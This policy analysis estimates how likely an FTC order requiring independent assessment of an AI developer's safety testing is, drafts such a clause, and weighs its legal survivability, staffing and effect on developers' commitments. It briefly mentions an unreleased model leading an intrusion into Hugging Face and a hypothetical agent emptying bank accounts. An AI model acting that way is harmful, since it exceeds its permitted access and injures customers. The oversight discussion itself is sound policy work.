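The estimated chance that an AI developer will be under an FTC order requiring independent assessments by January 2029 is about 5%. The inputs are illustrative and based on judgment, not measurement. The table gives a plausible range for each input, and the last column shows how the estimate changes if only that input changes.

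| Step | Low | Middle | High | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FTC sues a leading developer | 20% | 40% | 60% | 2.5% to 7.6% |
| The case rests substantially on safety claims | 25% | 45% | 70% | 2.8% to 7.8% |
| The case ends in an order | 65% | 80% | 90% | 4.1% to 5.7% |
| The order requires an assessor of safety work | 10% | 35% | 70% | 1.4% to 10.1% |

The estimate depends most on the probability that an order would require independent assessments. That probability could double if FTC lawyers allege a failed safety programme instead of a single false sentence, so how they draft the complaint may matter as much as whether they file one. The probability of a settlement affects the estimate much less, because most FTC cases settle.

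Using all the low figures gives 0.3%, and using all the high ones gives 26%. Both extremes are more likely than they would be if the steps were independent, because a single event could change several steps at once. For example, if a commercial AI agent emptied thousands of customers' bank accounts after its developer had advertised strong safeguards, the FTC would be more likely to sue, to focus on safety and to demand outside checks. With inputs of 70%, 70%, 80% and 60%, the probability of an order with independent assessments would be about 24%.

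### A draft assessment clause

The FTC has never published an assessment clause for the safety testing of advanced AI models. One could borrow from its 2019 Facebook settlement and its Herbalife order, and might read:

1. Before releasing a covered model, the company must complete every test that its published safety framework requires for that model. It must record the date, the model version and the result.
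2. A covered model is any model the company offers to customers, or any unreleased model that can run commands on a computer.
3. The company must give the FTC and the assessor 30 days' notice before changing its framework. For five years it may not remove a test that the framework contained on the date of this order, unless the FTC agrees.
4. The company must give the assessor access to covered models, test logs, incident reports, release decisions and any employee the assessor asks to interview.
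5. The assessor must have no financial interest in the company or its competitors, and must not have tested the company's models or advised it in the past two years. The FTC must approve the assessor, the work plan and the budget, and the company may not dismiss the assessor without the FTC's consent.
6. The assessor must report on each major release within 30 days and on the whole programme every year, for ten years.
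7. The assessor must send each report to the company and the FTC at the same time. The FTC will publish it within 60 days, after removing trade secrets and dangerous technical details.

#### Whose standard to use

The clause holds the developer to its own framework because the developer told the public it would follow it, which makes the requirement easy to connect to a deception charge. A company could escape the requirement by weakening its framework, so the third point keeps the existing tests in place for five years. Some tests will become useless sooner, as models improve and start to answer every question correctly. The FTC would then have to agree to a replacement, and it would probably need advice from an outside expert.

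An outside standard would prevent a company from choosing the tests it is judged by, but the main candidates are quite general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. Both are more useful for organising a safety programme than for deciding whether a particular model passed a test. If the FTC wrote detailed tests itself, it would come close to being the all-purpose AI regulator that Ferguson does not want. It has also avoided writing AI rules, and earlier in 2026 Mufarrige said the agency had "no appetite for anything AI-related" in new rulemaking, according to a podcast from the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

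#### Unreleased models and the timing of reports

The second point covers unreleased models because one of them led the intrusion into Hugging Face. The FTC could justify covering them only if its complaint alleged that the developer had misled customers about how it controlled such models, or had treated people unfairly by failing to control the models. If the case were about false claims of testing before release, a court might well limit the second point to models on sale.

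Giving an assessor access to these models creates its own security risk, so the assessor should work on the company's premises, and transcripts about weapons should stay there. For tests that involve classified information, the assessor would need a security clearance or would have to rely on a government agency to confirm that the test took place.

An assessment every two years, as in most earlier orders, would be too slow, because a developer can release and replace several models in that time. A report might then describe tests of a product that nobody uses any more. Reporting within 30 days of a release would keep the findings current without giving the assessor a veto over launches. A veto would protect the public more, but the FTC would find it much harder to defend in court as a response to a misleading claim.

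Publishing the assessor's reports matters more for an AI developer than it did for Google or Facebook, because subscribers can't check a model test themselves and outside researchers could spot mistakes in the assessor's methods. A useful report would record each test the company promised, whether the company ran it on the released version, and what evidence the assessor saw.

### Whether the clause would survive LabMD

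The appeals court rejected the FTC's order against LabMD because a judge could not tell from its text what the company had to do. The draft's first point mostly avoids that problem. If the FTC complained that a developer had skipped a test, the judge would check whether the framework included it and then whether the company's records showed it had been run. The two sides would not need experts to argue about whether a reasonable developer would have run the test.

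Vague language in the framework, such as OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently" minimise risk, would bring the problem back. The order could instead require OpenAI to record its decision, and the evidence for it, before release.

A developer could satisfy a very precise clause by completing every required test and still release a dangerous model. The FTC could reduce this risk by letting the assessor run additional tests and publish the results. A bad result would not by itself violate the order, so the company would not be fined for failing a standard it could not have known in advance. But if the company kept advertising the model as safe, the FTC could bring a new charge and use the assessor's report as evidence.

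### Who could do the assessments

Few organisations can test the most capable models, and fewer still are independent of the companies that build them. Large accounting firms have experience with FTC assessments and enough staff, but most of their auditors have never tested whether a model will help with a cyberattack. Specialist evaluators such as METR have the skills for this kind of testing, but they are small, and the draft's two-year rule would exclude any that had recently tested the developer's models.

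The FTC could relax that rule, but then an evaluator might have to judge its own work. It would be better to divide the job. An accounting firm could check dates, versions and release decisions, and specialists from universities or security companies could repeat a sample of the tests. The assessor would not need to repeat them all, because most of the draft's first point can be checked against records.

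The work is manageable for one company. If each major release needed six people for three months, and the developer made four such releases a year, the assessments would take six person-years annually. Doing the same for five developers would take 30 person-years, which could be hard to staff while those companies were also looking for the outside auditors they promised in the Joint Commitment. Developers can pay much higher salaries than a nonprofit, so they might also hire away the best assessors.

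The FTC's investigation could make the shortage worse. Capelouto and Gold reported in September that the agency would probably demand information from METR as well as the developers. An evaluator that expects expensive legal demands may do less of this work. The FTC could help by making the developer pay the assessor's legal costs and by limiting what it asks the assessor to hand over.

### Whether developers would promise less

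Enforcement could lead developers to publish fewer safety commitments, or to make them too vague to test. A developer publishes a commitment because it expects some benefit, such as winning business customers, attracting researchers or persuading governments to leave it alone. An FTC case makes every specific promise riskier, including promises the developer intends to keep, because the developer's lawyers can't be certain that every team will follow them.

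For five years, the draft clause would stop the developer under the order from dropping its existing tests. It would not bind the developer's competitors, which might respond by replacing "three weeks of external testing" with "appropriate testing" in their own safety promises.

When a developer deletes a promise to give outside experts three weeks, researchers and customers lose useful information if the developer was keeping the promise, and only false reassurance if it wasn't. Nobody knows how many published commitments developers keep, which is a good reason to check them.

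California's requirement to publish a safety framework somewhat limits how vague developers can make their safety claims, and so do the demands of business customers. A bank that asks how a developer tested its model is unlikely to be satisfied with hearing that it was tested "appropriately", particularly if a competitor gives dates and results.

The FTC can influence companies' willingness to make safety promises through its choice of cases. If it begins with a developer that invented a test or hid a bad result, other companies can protect themselves by telling the truth about what they have done. But if the first case is against a company that narrowly missed an unusually ambitious promise, other companies' lawyers will advise them not to make ambitious promises. The agency could also make clear that a developer may change a commitment for the future if it announces the change before acting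 on it, which would give companies less to fear from making promises they might later need to revise.
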